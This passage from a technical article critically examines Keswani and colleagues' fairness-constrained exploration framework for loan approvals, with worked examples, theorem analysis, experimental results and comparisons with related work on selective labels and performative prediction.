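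Keswani and colleagues gradually raise the exploit cap in their experiments, setting it to 0.075*t*^0.2 in round *t*. This gives the following budgets:

| Round | Exploit cap | Exploratory loans per 1,000 exploit approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 88 |
| 10 | 11.9% | 37 |
| 20 | 13.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 15.0% | 0 |

After round 32 the formula gives a negative number, so exploration ends. If the applicant population may change, the authors recommend some exploration in every round, which this schedule doesn't provide.

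### Exploit fairness

With exploit fairness, the lender adds a condition to the training in the first step. The framework accepts any common fairness measure. The experiments limit the gap in approval rates:

|P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)| ≤ a set tolerance,

where both rates cover only the exploit region. Unlike true positive rates, these don't depend on repayment outcomes.

Suppose that, in the example, an unconstrained classifier approves 940 of the 1,800 people from group A in the exploit region (52%) and 60 of the 200 from group B (30%). If the lender requires equal approval rates and keeps the total at 1,000 approvals, it approves 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, or 50% of each group.

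Keswani and colleagues describe this as an implicit form of exploration, because the lender approves more people from group B and sees whether they repay. The lender already knows the 40 additional borrowers' types, so their outcomes only refine existing estimates. But the constraint can also affect the explore region, where the lender normally uses the classifier's predictions as lottery weights. If constrained training raises the predictions for group B, its members also become more likely to get exploratory loans. For a lender with no separate exploration step, these effects may be its only source of repayment data on people it would otherwise reject.

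Exploit fairness doesn't always produce more data. The lender could also equalise the rates by cutting group A's to 30%, which would leave 540 approvals in group A and 60 in group B. It would then see 400 fewer outcomes, and its exploration budget would fall from 88 loans to 52. A lender trying to maximise revenue has a reason not to do this if most of those 400 people would have repaid. The algorithm includes a minimum approval share, *λ*, which could rule out such large cuts, but the experiments set it to zero.

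### Explore fairness

The lottery needs a weight *g* for every type in the explore region. The only requirement is that *g* is above zero, so that everyone has some chance of a loan. The simplest choice gives everyone the same weight. A lender that trusts its classifier to some extent outside the exploit region can use

*g*_clf(*x*, *z*) ∝ *β* + (1 − *β*)*f*(*x*, *z*),

where *f* is 1 if the classifier would approve the applicant and 0 if not. With *β* at 0.1, a person the classifier would reject gets a tenth of the weight of a person it would approve. In the experiments, *β* is zero and *f* is the predicted probability, so someone with a 90% prediction has nine times the weight of someone with 10%.

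Suppose the predictions in the explore region average 60% for group A and 30% for group B. The total weights are 600 × 0.6 = 360 and 400 × 0.3 = 120, so group B gets a quarter of the 88 exploratory loans, or 22, although it makes up 40% of the region. This saves the lender money if the predictions are right. But if the predictions for group B are too low because the lender has made few loans to that group, the lottery gives it too little weight.

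Keswani and colleagues' fair version multiplies the weight by the group's share of the explore region:

*g*_fair(*x*, *z*) ∝ *g*_clf(*x*, *z*) × P(group *z* | explore region).

The fairness constraint on exploration is meant to keep each group's share of the exploratory loans close to its share of the region. Group B would then receive 40% of the 88 loans, or about 35. Since group B makes up 20% of all applicants, its members would receive exploratory loans at a higher rate than other applicants.

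The formula doesn't have this effect if the lender uses it as a weight for each applicant. The total weights become 600 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 216 for group A and 400 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 48 for group B, so group B gets only 16 loans, fewer than without the fairness rule. A group's size now counts twice, in the number of its members in the lottery and in each member's weight. Even with equal predictions, group B's share would fall from 40% to 31%.

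To get the intended result, the lender can first draw a group, with probability equal to its share of the region, and then draw a person within it using *g*_clf. In the formula, this means dividing each person's *g*_clf by the total for their group. The appendix on the experiments repeats the original formula and doesn't mention this division. The population in one experiment is 93% white and 7% Black. If the explore region had the same mix, the formula as written would give a white person about 13 times the weight of a Black person with the same prediction. The variant that the paper labels "explore fairness" may therefore have favoured the majority.

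The paper also suggests rules for exploring equal numbers from each group. These rules divide the weight by the group's share of *all* applicants, with or without the classifier's predictions. The table gives the expected number of exploratory loans under each rule.

| Lottery rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for everyone | 53 | 35 |
| *g*_clf | 66 | 22 |
| *g*_fair as a weight per applicant | 72 | 16 |
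| *g*_fair with the group drawn first | 53 | 35 |
| Equal-numbers rule without predictions | 24 | 64 |
| Equal-numbers rule with predictions | 38 | 50 |

Neither version of the equal-numbers rule produces 44 loans for each group here. The version without predictions gives the groups equal numbers only if each group makes up the same share of the explore region as of all applicants. The version with predictions also requires the average prediction to be the same for both groups. A lender that wants exactly equal numbers can draw 44 people from each group.

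When the classifier is very inaccurate or biased in the explore region, Keswani and colleagues recommend not using its predictions there. Giving everyone the same weight already produces the group shares that *g*_fair aims for. If the lender draws the group first, *g*_fair has the advantage of still favouring the more promising applicants within each group.

### Why each rule alone leaves a gap

The next table combines the two rules, using the version of *g*_fair that works as intended. The approval rates cover all 3,000 applicants.

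| Fairness rule | Exploit approvals (A / B) | Exploratory loans (A / B) | Overall approval rate (A / B) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 940 / 60 | 66 / 22 | 42% / 14% | 28 |
| Exploit only | 900 / 100 | 66 / 22 | 40% / 20% | 20 |
| Explore only | 940 / 60 | 53 / 35 | 41% / 16% | 26 |
| Both | 900 / 100 | 53 / 35 | 40% / 23% | 17 |

Exploit fairness equalizes approval rates in the exploit region, but two thirds of group B's applicants are outside it, compared with a quarter of group A's. Most people in the explore region are rejected whatever their group, so the overall gap is still 20 points. The lender also learns slowly about group B's unfamiliar types. At 22 loans a round, it needs five rounds to see 100 outcomes from them, while at 35 loans a round it would need three.

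Explore fairness speeds up this learning but changes only 13 loans in the round and leaves the 22-point gap in the exploit region unchanged. It also stops helping a type once that type moves into the exploit region, because the classifier then makes the decision. If the classifier is biased against group B, the lender can collect good data on a type and still reject too many of its members.

Even with both rules, the gap is 17 points, because 88 loans are few for 1,000 people. The gap can shrink further as more of group B's types enter the exploit region. Both rules apply only to groups the lender has defined in advance, so other groups may remain unexplored.

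### What the theorems guarantee

Keswani and colleagues prove three results about the default cap, each group's results over time, and convergence to the best classifier. They assume that the old rule *f*₀ meets the default cap and approves at least a share *λ* of applicants. The convergence result requires *f*₀ to meet a slightly stricter cap. They also assume that applicants in every round come independently from the same population, and that the lender learns all outcomes, without errors, before the next round.

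Each round must also have enough applicants. The minimum number grows slightly faster than linearly with |*D*|, the number of possible combinations of features, group and outcome. It rises steeply as the tolerated error *ε* shrinks, and also rises as *τ* or *λ* falls. It depends only weakly on *δ*, the chance that the guarantee fails, and on *σ*, the smallest lottery weight of any type as a share of the total weight. This share is largest when all types have the same weight.

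Under Theorem 4.1, the lender keeps to the default cap in any given round with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

P(default | approved) ≤ *α*.

This holds for every lottery rule with positive weights, so a lender can favour one group in exploration and still keep the cap. The probability applies to each round separately, so with *δ* at 5%, a lender could break the cap in an average of two out of forty rounds.

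Theorem 4.2 concerns the classifier's *utility* for each group, which can be the lender's revenue, its accuracy or another measure. For every group *z*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

Utilₜ(*fₜ*, *z*) ≥ max Utilₜ(*fᵢ*, *z*) − *ε*, over all earlier classifiers *fᵢ*.

So for each group's types in the current exploit region, the new classifier is almost as good as any previous one, or better. If the measure is revenue, the theorem is only about what the lender earns from the group, so the group's members could still receive fewer loans.

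The theorem also requires a separate classifier for each group. The proof treats training as a separate problem for each group, with its own default cap, but the algorithm applies one cap to everyone. The proof doesn't cover this shared cap, under which the lender might approve fewer people from group B so that it can make risky but profitable loans to group A. It also doesn't cover exploit fairness, which links the groups because the lender may have to accept lower revenue from one group to bring the approval rates closer together.

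Theorem 4.3 compares the classifier with the best one the lender could choose if it knew the true population and had to meet the same default cap. For each group, let *σ*(*z*) be the smallest lottery weight of any type in that group, as a share of all the weights. If the exploit cap is *α* − *ε*, then after at least 1/*σ*(*z*) rounds, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

Util(*fₜ*, *z*) ≥ Util(*f*_opt, *z*) − *ε*.

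After 1/*σ*(*z*) rounds, even the group's least explored type has accumulated enough weight to enter the exploit region. A higher weight for a group therefore shortens its waiting time, which is the formal argument for explore fairness. But the weights are shares of a total, so raising one group's weight lowers another's.

Suppose each group has ten types.

| Lottery weights | Rounds for group A | Rounds for group B |
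|---|---|---|
| All types equal | 20 | 20 |
| Group B's types count double | 30 | 15 |
| Same, but one of group B's types has only a tenth of its doubled weight | 28 | 141 |

In the last row, group B still receives almost two thirds of the exploratory loans, but the bound depends on its least explored type. A lender that uses predicted probabilities as weights can easily leave a type barely explored, since a prediction of 1% gives a person very little chance in the lottery. Explore fairness that only fixes each group's total does not prevent this. The bounds are upper limits on the time the lender needs, so it may reach a good classifier sooner.

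### How many applicants the guarantees need, and how soon outcomes must arrive

The proof of Theorem 4.1 gives an explicit sample size:

*n* ≥ (12|*D*|/(*τε*³)) · (1/(*α*ₓ*λ*)) · log(|*D*|/(*δσ*)),

where *α*ₓ is the part of the default cap set aside for exploration, 7.5% in the example. With ten score bands, two groups and two outcomes, |*D*| is 40. Let *τ* and *λ* both be 0.5, let *δ* be 5%, and give every type the same weight, so that *σ* is 1/20. In the proof, the false discovery rate in the exploit region can exceed its cap by up to 14*ε*/*λ*. To keep this excess to one percentage point, *ε* must be about 0.00036. The lender would then need more than five quadrillion applicants in every round.

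Keswani and colleagues' larger experiment had about 6,300 people per round. The bound is a sufficient condition for the worst case. The algorithm can work with far fewer applicants, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will. They also don't cover *λ* = 0, the setting used in the experiments, because the formula divides by *λ*.

The paper suggests reducing |*D*| by grouping similar types into clusters, if almost everyone in a cluster has the same outcome. Loan applicants rarely form such clusters. Near the break-even point, about 71% of similar applicants repay and 29% default, so a lender would need more information about them to form clusters with nearly uniform outcomes.

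The timing assumption is also hard to meet. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a bank that decides on new applicants every year, and elsewhere they define a good outcome as repayment within two years. Such a bank would have to choose its second batch of borrowers before it knew all the outcomes of the first. It could use two-year rounds, but the 20 rounds in the example would then take 40 years. If it updated its model with the outcomes it had so far, defaults could make up too large a share of the early data, because a borrower can default within months, while full repayment takes the whole term of the loan.

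## Do these constraints speed up learning, and why does the gain fade?

In experiments by Keswani and colleagues, lenders with exploit fairness approved a larger share of good applicants in the early rounds than lenders with no fairness constraint. This lead disappeared in later rounds. Keswani and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints speed up data collection at first and matter less once the lender has enough data. Their results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because most of the differences in revenue are small and a lender can approve more good applicants without having learned anything.

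### What the experiments did

The larger experiment uses a newer version of the Adult dataset, which covers about 251,000 people in California. The data contain no actual lending, so an income above $50,000 stands in for repaying a loan. To compare groups by race, the researchers kept only white people (93% of those kept) and Black people (7%). They split the data at random into 40 parts of about 6,300 people, built the lender's opening records from the first part, and presented one of the other parts in each round. They repeated this 50 times with new splits, using the payoffs of 200 and 500 introduced earlier and a 15% cap on the false discovery rate.

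The opening records are deliberately biased, with about nine high earners for every low earner. This selects people by outcome, not by race or gender. A lender starting with these records will be too optimistic about new applicants, but it can correct this through ordinary lending because the people it wrongly approves default. This setup therefore only partly tests the harder problem, in which past decisions shut out good borrowers from one group.

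The smaller experiment uses German Credit, which describes real borrowers but has only 1,000 records. The researchers drew 500 people from it each round, with replacement. Over 40 rounds, each person would appear about 20 times, so the later rounds mostly test the model on people it may already have seen.

Both experiments compare the four combinations of exploit and explore fairness with five other methods. The *offline classifier* trains once on the first part of the data with every outcome visible, which no real lender could do. The *fair classifier* limits the gap in approval rates and retrains every round, but never explores. The other three are the stochastic policies of Kilbertus and colleagues, the bounded exploration of Yang and colleagues, and a method by Rateike and colleagues (2022) that first learns a less biased representation of the data. The results for race on Adult are averages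 per round, with gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Revenue (thousands) | False discovery rate | Approval gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 71.5 | 15% | 2 | 8 |
| Exploit fairness only | 73.0 | 15% | 2 | 8 |
| Explore fairness only | 74.7 | 15% | 3 | 7 |
| Both | 74.1 | 15% | 1 | 6 |
| Offline classifier | 75.7 | 14% | 3 | 12 |
| Fair classifier, no exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 3 | 11 |
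| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9 | 12% | 3 | 9 |
| Yang and colleagues | −14.7 | 35% | 12 | 12 |
| Rateike and co-authors | −17.2 | 12% | 2 | 2 |

At a false discovery rate of 15%, a loan earns 95 on average, so revenue of 71,500 implies about 750 approvals per round, or 12% of applicants. A two-point approval gap is therefore larger than it looks, since it could mean rates of 12% and 10%.

The last row shows a loss, although a lender with a 12% false discovery rate should make a profit. According to the paper, this method approved many bad risks in its first rounds. If those rounds were much larger than the later ones, their losses could outweigh the later profits even though the average false discovery rate stayed low.

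The paper's appendix has the results for gender on Adult, where the two groups are about equal in size. The next table shows these results beside those for German Credit, where the groups are also men and women.

| Method | Adult: revenue (thousands) | Adult: approval gap | Adult: TPR gap | German: revenue (thousands) | German: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 75.6 | 9 | 15 | 6.4 | 8 |
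| Exploit fairness only | 78.1 | 7 | 7 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Explore fairness only | 77.9 | 8 | 11 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Both | 78.0 | 7 | 8 | 8.8 | 6 |
| Offline classifier | 80.4 | 10 | 15 | 9.7 | 15 |
| Fair classifier, no exploration | 72.4 | 2 | 3 | 8.7 | 6 |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 66.1 | 15 | 23 | 9.7 | 9 |
| Yang and colleagues | −45.3 | 9 | 2 | −1.7 | 6 |
| Rateike and co-authors | −17.1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 5 |

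### Are the differences larger than chance?

The paper reports a measure of spread for each revenue figure. In the race experiment, the spread is about 12,000 for each of the four variants, and their revenues differ by at most 3,200. Whether that difference is large depends on whether the spreads are standard errors or standard deviations. The paper calls them standard errors in the main results and standard deviations in the appendix, although they are about the same size in both places.

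The spreads can't be standard errors. The unconstrained variant's TPR gap in the race experiment averages 0.08, with a spread of 0.05. If 0.05 were the standard error of an average over 50 repetitions, the standard deviation would be 0.05 × √50 ≈ 0.35. But the gap lies between 0 and 1, so with an average of 0.08 its standard deviation can be at most √(0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.27.

If the numbers are standard deviations across the 50 repetitions, each average revenue in the race experiment has a standard error of about 1,700. The difference of 3,200 between explore fairness and no constraint then has a standard error of about 2,500, so it could easily be due to chance. If every variant used the same random splits, comparing them split by split would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

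The same calculation gives clearer results elsewhere:

- For gender on Adult, exploit fairness cut the TPR gap from 15 points to 7, and explore fairness cut it to 11. Both reductions are more than four times their standard errors. The revenue differences are within one standard error.
- For race, using both constraints cut the TPR gap from 8 points to 6, which is about twice the standard error. Since the paper rounds its figures to whole points, the true reduction could be half as large.
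- On German Credit, explore fairness raised revenue by 47%, from 6,400 to 9,400. That is more than three standard errors, but it only shows that the result holds when one redraws the same 1,000 people.

There is good evidence that the constraints narrowed the gap between men and women, but the evidence that they raised revenue comes mostly from the German Credit dataset.

The higher revenue in the race experiment probably came from better choices among all applicants, or from chance. Keswani and colleagues attribute it to approving more qualified people from the minority group, but the size of the groups makes this hard to believe. Each round has about 440 Black applicants. To earn 3,200 more from them at the average of 95 per loan, the lender would have to approve about 34 more of them, raising their approval rate by almost eight points. If they had started two points behind, they would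 have ended six points ahead, but the reported gap is only three points.

The formula for explore fairness, as printed, favours large groups, which is another reason to doubt that the constraint helped Black applicants. Explore fairness alone also had the widest approval gap of the four variants in the race experiment, but the difference was only one point after rounding, which is weak evidence.

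The default cap was also less reliable than the theorem guarantees. In the race experiment, all four variants had an average false discovery rate of 15%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Because that average equals the cap, the lender must have exceeded the cap much of the time.

### Does exploration add anything to a fair classifier?

The fair classifier without exploration is the most useful comparison, because it shows what a lender could achieve by adding a fairness constraint to its ordinary model. The results differ between the three experiments:

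- For race, the fair classifier earned about 3,000 less per round than the variant with both constraints and had a TPR gap of 11 points instead of 6.
- For gender, it earned 5,600 less than the variant with both constraints, but its TPR gap was only 3 points, compared with 7 to 15 for the four exploring variants.
- On German Credit, it did about as well as the variant with both constraints, and it earned 2,300 more than the variant that explored without any constraint.

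Keswani and colleagues recommend fairness in both exploration and exploitation as the most effective way to reduce disparities. That holds for race, but for gender, adding fairness in exploration to fairness in exploitation changed almost nothing. Only two methods had a smaller gender gap than the lender that never explored, and both lost money.

Exploratory loans can't account for most of this difference. Under the budget formula, they go to at most about 1% of applicants in a round. Even if they all went to one gender, they would change the approval gap by about two points, but the fair classifier's gap is five points smaller than the exploit-fairness variant's. A more likely cause is that exploit fairness covers only the exploit region, and the lender rejects nearly everyone outside it.

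The experiments don't include a lender that neither explores nor faces a fairness constraint. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much exploration achieves alone, or whether a fairness constraint helps more when the lender also explores.

The three methods from other papers may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers had to change Yang and colleagues' code so that it received one batch at a time. For the method of Kilbertus and colleagues, they kept a setting of 0.6 from the original experiments, under which the lender approves people with a 60% chance of repaying. At the payoffs used here, such a loan loses 80 on average. On German Credit this method still earned as much as the offline classifier and more than any of the four variants, but its false discovery rate was 24%, well above the cap. Its revenue implies that it made about 300 loans in a round of 500 applicants,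 compared with about 50 for the unconstrained variant, so it also collected far more outcomes.

### Is the early gain a sign of faster learning?

The claim about speed is based on graphs of the true positive rate in each round. On Adult, for both race and gender, the rate was higher at first with exploit fairness than without constraints, but the unconstrained variant later matched or exceeded it. On German Credit, the fairness constraints also led to high rates for both groups. The paper's text attributes the early lead on Adult to exploit fairness and doesn't report a similar lead for explore fairness, the rule designed to collect data.

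A fairness constraint can raise the true positive rate without improving the lender's data. The invented lender from the previous section approves 60 people from group B without a constraint and 100 with one. If 28 of the 40 additional borrowers repay, the group's true positive rate rises in the first round, before the lender has trained on any new outcomes. The lender will have more data in the next round, but this first increase comes directly from the constraint.

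A researcher could separate the two effects with the same datasets. After each round, they would train the same unconstrained classifier separately on the outcomes each variant had collected, then test them all on people whose outcomes are known. If exploit fairness speeds up learning, the classifier trained on its data should do better. Keswani and colleagues don't report such a test.

The true positive rates of all four variants also rose over time, and part of that rise may not come from learning either. The cap on defaults in the exploit region rises over time, which lets the lender approve riskier people each round. In the earlier example with two score distributions, a lender that knew both distributions would still need a cutoff of 681 to meet the opening cap of 7.5%, and it would approve 65% of the people who would repay. With a looser cap, it could use its most profitable cutoff,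 673, and approve 71% of them. On Adult, the lender's false discovery rate stayed close to the overall cap, which suggests the caps limited its approvals for much longer than in this example.

All four variants share this schedule, so it can't explain exploit fairness's early lead. But the schedule complicates the comparison with the fair classifier, whose true positive rate often stagnated or fell. The paper describes that classifier as using the 15% cap, so it would not have had the same boost from a loosening limit.

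No independent replication of the speed-up seems to have appeared by December 2026. Later papers cite the framework but study other problems. *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, for example, lists it as a method for online classification but studies how to check a lender's fairness at low cost. The simulations by Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to a replication, but they tested exploration without any fairness constraint.

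### Why more data matter less over time

If the early gain is at least partly real, the simplest reason for it to fade is that each new outcome changes an estimate less than the one before. The score band used throughout, in which 85% of applicants would repay and the lender needs more than 71.4% to do so, shows how quickly this happens. In this example, the lender makes 10 exploratory loans per round in the band without explore fairness and 16 with it, about the same increase as in the previous section. The table gives the chance that the lender would wrongly reject the band if it decided after a given number of rounds.

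| Rounds of data | 10 loans per round | 16 loans per round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| 2 | 7% | 2% | 5 points |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.03 points |

The lender with explore fairness always has 60% more data. After five rounds the extra data hardly matters, because both lenders almost always make the right decision.

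The framework also removes applicants from exploration as it learns. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lottery weights are predicted chances of repayment, an applicant type with a 30% prediction leaves the explore region after two rounds, and one with a 10% prediction leaves after six. A type with a 1% prediction would leave after 51 rounds, longer than the experiment lasted. Over time, explore fairness therefore applies only to the least promising types.

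These two mechanisms make the variants' classifiers more alike. In the convergence theorem, the lottery weights affect how soon a lender learns the best classifier, but not which classifier is best. Lenders with and without explore fairness should therefore end up with similar classifiers.

A third cause is the planned schedule, under which the exploration budget falls to zero in round 32. If the number of exploit approvals stays constant, 63% of all exploratory loans come in the first ten rounds. After round 31, explore fairness would no longer affect who gets exploratory loans, even if the lender had learned nothing.

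The budget is also small throughout. On Adult, the formula allows roughly 650 exploratory loans in the whole run, about 2% of all approvals. If Black applicants received 7% of these, they would get about 45 loans over 40 rounds. Distributing so few loans differently seems unlikely to raise revenue by thousands in every round.

Shrinking estimation error and a shrinking exploration budget would both make the gain fade, so the experiments can't show which one was responsible. A run with a constant budget would help distinguish them.

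### A theory in which temporary help is enough

Independent research supports the idea that help for a group can be temporary. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies a bandit model of hiring. Firms arrive one after another, each hires one worker from a set of candidates, and all firms share their records of how past workers performed. No firm is prejudiced, and workers from the majority and the minority are equally skilled on average. But firms need separate data on each group, because the same exam result or reference letter may mean different things for different groups.

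Unlucky early data can therefore lock out minority workers, just as they can close the score band to good borrowers. How often this happens depends on the groups' relative sizes. When the groups are equally large, regret (the total loss) grows roughly in proportion to √*N*, where *N* is the number of firms. A hundred times as many firms then lose only about ten times as much in total, so the loss per firm falls. When one group is smaller, expected regret grows roughly in proportion to *N*, so the loss per firm doesn't fall.

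Komiyama and Noda compare two subsidies for hiring workers about whom firms know little. The first shrinks as data accumulate but never ends, and its total cost grows roughly with √*N*, where *N* is the number of firms. The second stops once there are enough data on the minority. It keeps regret at about √*N*, and its total cost hardly grows with *N*. This subsidy can safely end because workers' characteristics vary. Once firms can interpret those characteristics reasonably well, they will hire some minority workers without a subsidy and keep learning from them.

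The second subsidy ends when the data are good enough, whereas the exploration schedule on Adult ends after a fixed number of rounds, which could be too early if learning is slower than planned. Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat and co-authors (2020) in which the effects of affirmative action didn't last if it ended before people's beliefs had changed.

Temporary help may work less well in lending than it does in the model, for two reasons. First, a firm in the model always hires someone and so always learns something, but a lender can reject everybody. Second, the groups in the model are equally skilled, so any rule that learns well will eventually hire from both in proportion to their numbers. If a lender's groups repay at different rates, its approval rates would still be unequal after it had learned everything.

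### The effect on who is approved can last

Exploit fairness changes a lender's decisions as well as its data, and the change in decisions doesn't have to fade. On the Adult dataset, with people grouped by gender, it produced the smallest gap in approval rates in every round, including rounds when its lead in true positive rate had disappeared.

Exploit fairness makes the invented lender approve 40 more people from group B in each round. Suppose the lender learns from the data that 85% of such people repay. A lender without the constraint would learn this too, perhaps more slowly, and would start approving them because they are profitable. At that point the constraint no longer changes anything, so both of its effects end.

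Now suppose that only 60% repay. After a few hundred loans the lender knows this quite precisely, so further loans teach it little. An unconstrained lender would reject these people, while the constrained one would still approve 40 of them in every round and lose 3,200 on them. Whether that loss is worthwhile now depends on how much one values equal approval rates.

A constraint on exploration has no such lasting effect because it applies only to people the lender is still learning about. A lender that wanted fairness rules only to learn faster could drop both constraints once its estimates were precise, but one that wanted equal approval rates for their own sake would have to keep exploit fairness.

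### When the gain should not fade

The fade in the experiments depends on a population that never changes. Valdrighi and colleagues list the framework among methods that assume this. But real applicants change, and *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, gives the example of loan applicants whose profiles shift with the economy or with who decides to apply. It concludes that a lender has to maintain fairness over time rather than achieve it once.

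When applicants change, old outcomes lose their value and the lender's estimates stop improving. If only the last two rounds of data were still relevant, the lender in the table above would never have more than two rounds to learn from. Each time it reassessed the band, its chance of wrongly rejecting the band would be 7% without explore fairness and 2% with it. The gain would be smaller than at the start, but it would not disappear.

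The gain fades later when repayment is slow. If outcomes arrive two years late and the lender makes decisions once a year, it has no new evidence until the third year, so the ten-point difference in the first row of the table appears then. The gain still fades eventually if the population is stable. If the population is changing, some of the evidence will be out of date when it arrives.

### When lending changes the borrowers

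Loans can also change how likely people are to repay later, so a lender's decisions can shift the population, and a fairness constraint can affect what there is to learn. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that even when decisions affect people only once, common fairness criteria don't generally improve a group's condition over time, and can harm a group when an unconstrained lender would not. Valdrighi and colleagues summarise this work and a later study by D'Amour and co-authors (2020) as showing that being fair in every round doesn't guarantee fairness in the long run.

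Suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 20 points and defaulting lowers it by 50. The 40 additional borrowers from group B then gain 9.5 points each on average if 85% of them repay, but lose 8 points each if only 60% do. In the second case, the group's scores fall, so the lender has to approve still riskier people in the next round to keep approval rates equal, and the constraint harms the group more over time.

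A model can be useful in such a setting if it remains the best fit for the population that results from using it. Researchers call such a model *stable*, and they call the study of models that influence what they predict *performative prediction*. If the population responds only moderately to each model, a lender that sees every outcome can reach a stable model by retraining repeatedly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that this can fail when the lender retrains only on approved applicants. The new model can end up as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if the population doesn't respond at all.

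The paper's remedy is to set a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and to train against a pessimistic loss that covers the whole range. To find the limits, the lender assumes a maximum rate at which the chance of repaying can change with an applicant's features. For example, if 80% of borrowers with a score of 660 repay and the chance changes by at most half a percentage point per score point, then between 50% and 100% of applicants with a score of 600 would repay. The range narrows as the lender approves a wider variety of applicants.

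Let *d*₀ be the distance between the first model and the stable one, and *dₜ* the distance after *t* rounds of retraining. The paper proves that

*dₜ* ≤ *ηᵗd*₀ + *κ*(1 − *ηᵗ*)/(1 − *η*).

Here *η*, which must be below 1, measures how strongly the population's response carries over from one model to the next, and *κ* is the largest error that missing outcomes add in one round of retraining. As the lender retrains, the first term shrinks and the second grows towards *κ*/(1 − *η*), which is twice *κ* if *η* is 0.5 and ten times *κ* if *η* is 0.9. This is an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller, but it suggests that when borrowers respond strongly to lending decisions, a lender that still lacks outcomes may benefit from more data for as long as it operates.

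In the paper's simulation, a lender made decisions on 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, with a penalty for unequal approval rates between Black and white applicants. An applicant's score changed by

50 × (chance of repaying − 0.5) × (the model's predicted chance of repaying).

Someone with a 90% chance and a prediction of 80% gained 16 points, and someone with a 30% chance and a prediction of 20% lost 2. The average distance between the upper and lower limits for rejected applicants fell quickly to about 10 percentage points, then slowly to about 8, so some uncertainty remained even after 400 rounds. The method came close to matching a lender that saw every outcome, and closer than training on approved applicants alone did. Reusing data from earlier models, with a method that ignores the missing outcomes, made almost no difference.

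Every lender in the simulation had the same fairness penalty, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped any of them learn faster. The chance of repaying at a given score stayed fixed, which kept old outcomes useful even as people's scores moved. If applicants found ways to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, a lender relying on outcomes from earlier rounds would overestimate their chance of repaying.

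The method also requires a value for how fast the chance of repaying can change with the score. In the main simulation, the researchers supplied the correct value. They note that a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn it from approved applicants alone. In an appendix, they estimate it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

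## When does a fairness constraint slow learning down?

A fairness constraint changes who gets loans, and therefore what the lender can learn. Keswani and colleagues concluded that constraints speed up data collection early on. Several theoretical studies found that, under their conditions, a constraint makes a lender learn more slowly or lose more while it learns. These findings are compatible because the studies define fairness, exploration and learning speed differently.

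### When a lower cutoff narrows exploration

Yang and colleagues study bounded exploration, in which a lender approves everyone above a cutoff and a random share *ε* of the people between the cutoff and a lower bound. They prove in Proposition 1 that if a fairness constraint lowers a group's cutoff, the lender corrects its estimates for that group more slowly than it would without the constraint. If the constraint raises the cutoff, the lender corrects them faster. The lender estimates one number for each score distribution, such as the median, and speed here means how quickly the average error in that number shrinks.

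This happens because the lower bound depends on the cutoff. When the reference point is the estimated median score of people who would default, the lower bound is as many percentiles below that median as the cutoff is above it. If the cutoff is at the 80th percentile, the lower bound is at the 20th, and the lender explores the 60 percentile points between them. If a constraint lowers the cutoff to the 70th percentile, the lower bound rises to the 30th and the range shrinks to 40 percentile points.

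A lower cutoff also means more ordinary loans, but their outcomes don't make up for the lost exploration, because the method uses only a share *ε* of the outcomes above the cutoff. Suppose *ε* is 10% and 1,000 people apply who would default.

| | Cutoff at the 80th percentile | Cutoff at the 70th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | 200 | 300 |
| Exploratory loans | 60 | 40 |
| Defaults the lender sees | 260 | 340 |
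| Defaults it uses in its estimate | 80 | 70 |

With the constraint, the lender sees 80 more defaults but uses 10 fewer. It also loses the lowest scores it used to see, which are the most useful for detecting an estimate that is too high. The proof relies on the narrower range of scores, which makes the lender wait longer to fill each batch of data and so update less often. The same argument covers its estimate for people who would repay. In the printed algorithm, the lender also waits until both groups have filled a batch, so a constraint that slows one group can delay updates for the other.

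Which group the lender learns about more slowly depends on the constraint. Suppose two groups are equally large, half of each would repay, and group B's scores are 20 points lower than group A's, both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default. A lender that minimises errors would set cutoffs of 650 for group A and 630 for group B. If it must use one cutoff for everyone, it chooses 640. This raises group B's cutoff from the 84th to the 88th percentile of its defaulters' scores, so the lender explores more widely in group B and learns about it faster. But group B also gets fewer loans, and the share of its good borrowers who are approved falls from 84% to 79%.

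*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, reports this pattern in simulations with normally distributed scores. A single cutoff slowed the correction of estimates for the majority and sped it up for the minority, while equal opportunity had the opposite effect. The later paper repeats the comparison on the Adult dataset and on credit scores from the American company FICO for 174,048 people. The results agree with the proposition in direction, but the paper doesn't quantify the effect. Because the tests use the same algorithm as the proof, they can't show whether a lender that explores differently would also learn more slowly.

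A calculation for the example suggests it might not. The next table shows how many more or fewer applicants the lender needs for an equally precise estimate when the cutoff falls from the 80th percentile to the 70th. The calculation assumes that defaulters' scores follow a normal distribution with a known spread, that *ε* is 10%, and that the lender makes the best possible use of the outcomes it keeps.

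| Lower bound | Lender uses a tenth of the outcomes above the cutoff | Lender uses all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to the 30th percentile | 35% more applicants | 13% more applicants |
| Stays at the 20th percentile | No change | 7% fewer applicants |

The top left cell follows Yang and colleagues' rule. Under the same constraint, a lender would learn slightly faster if it left its lower bound unchanged and used every outcome, correcting for unequal chances of approval.

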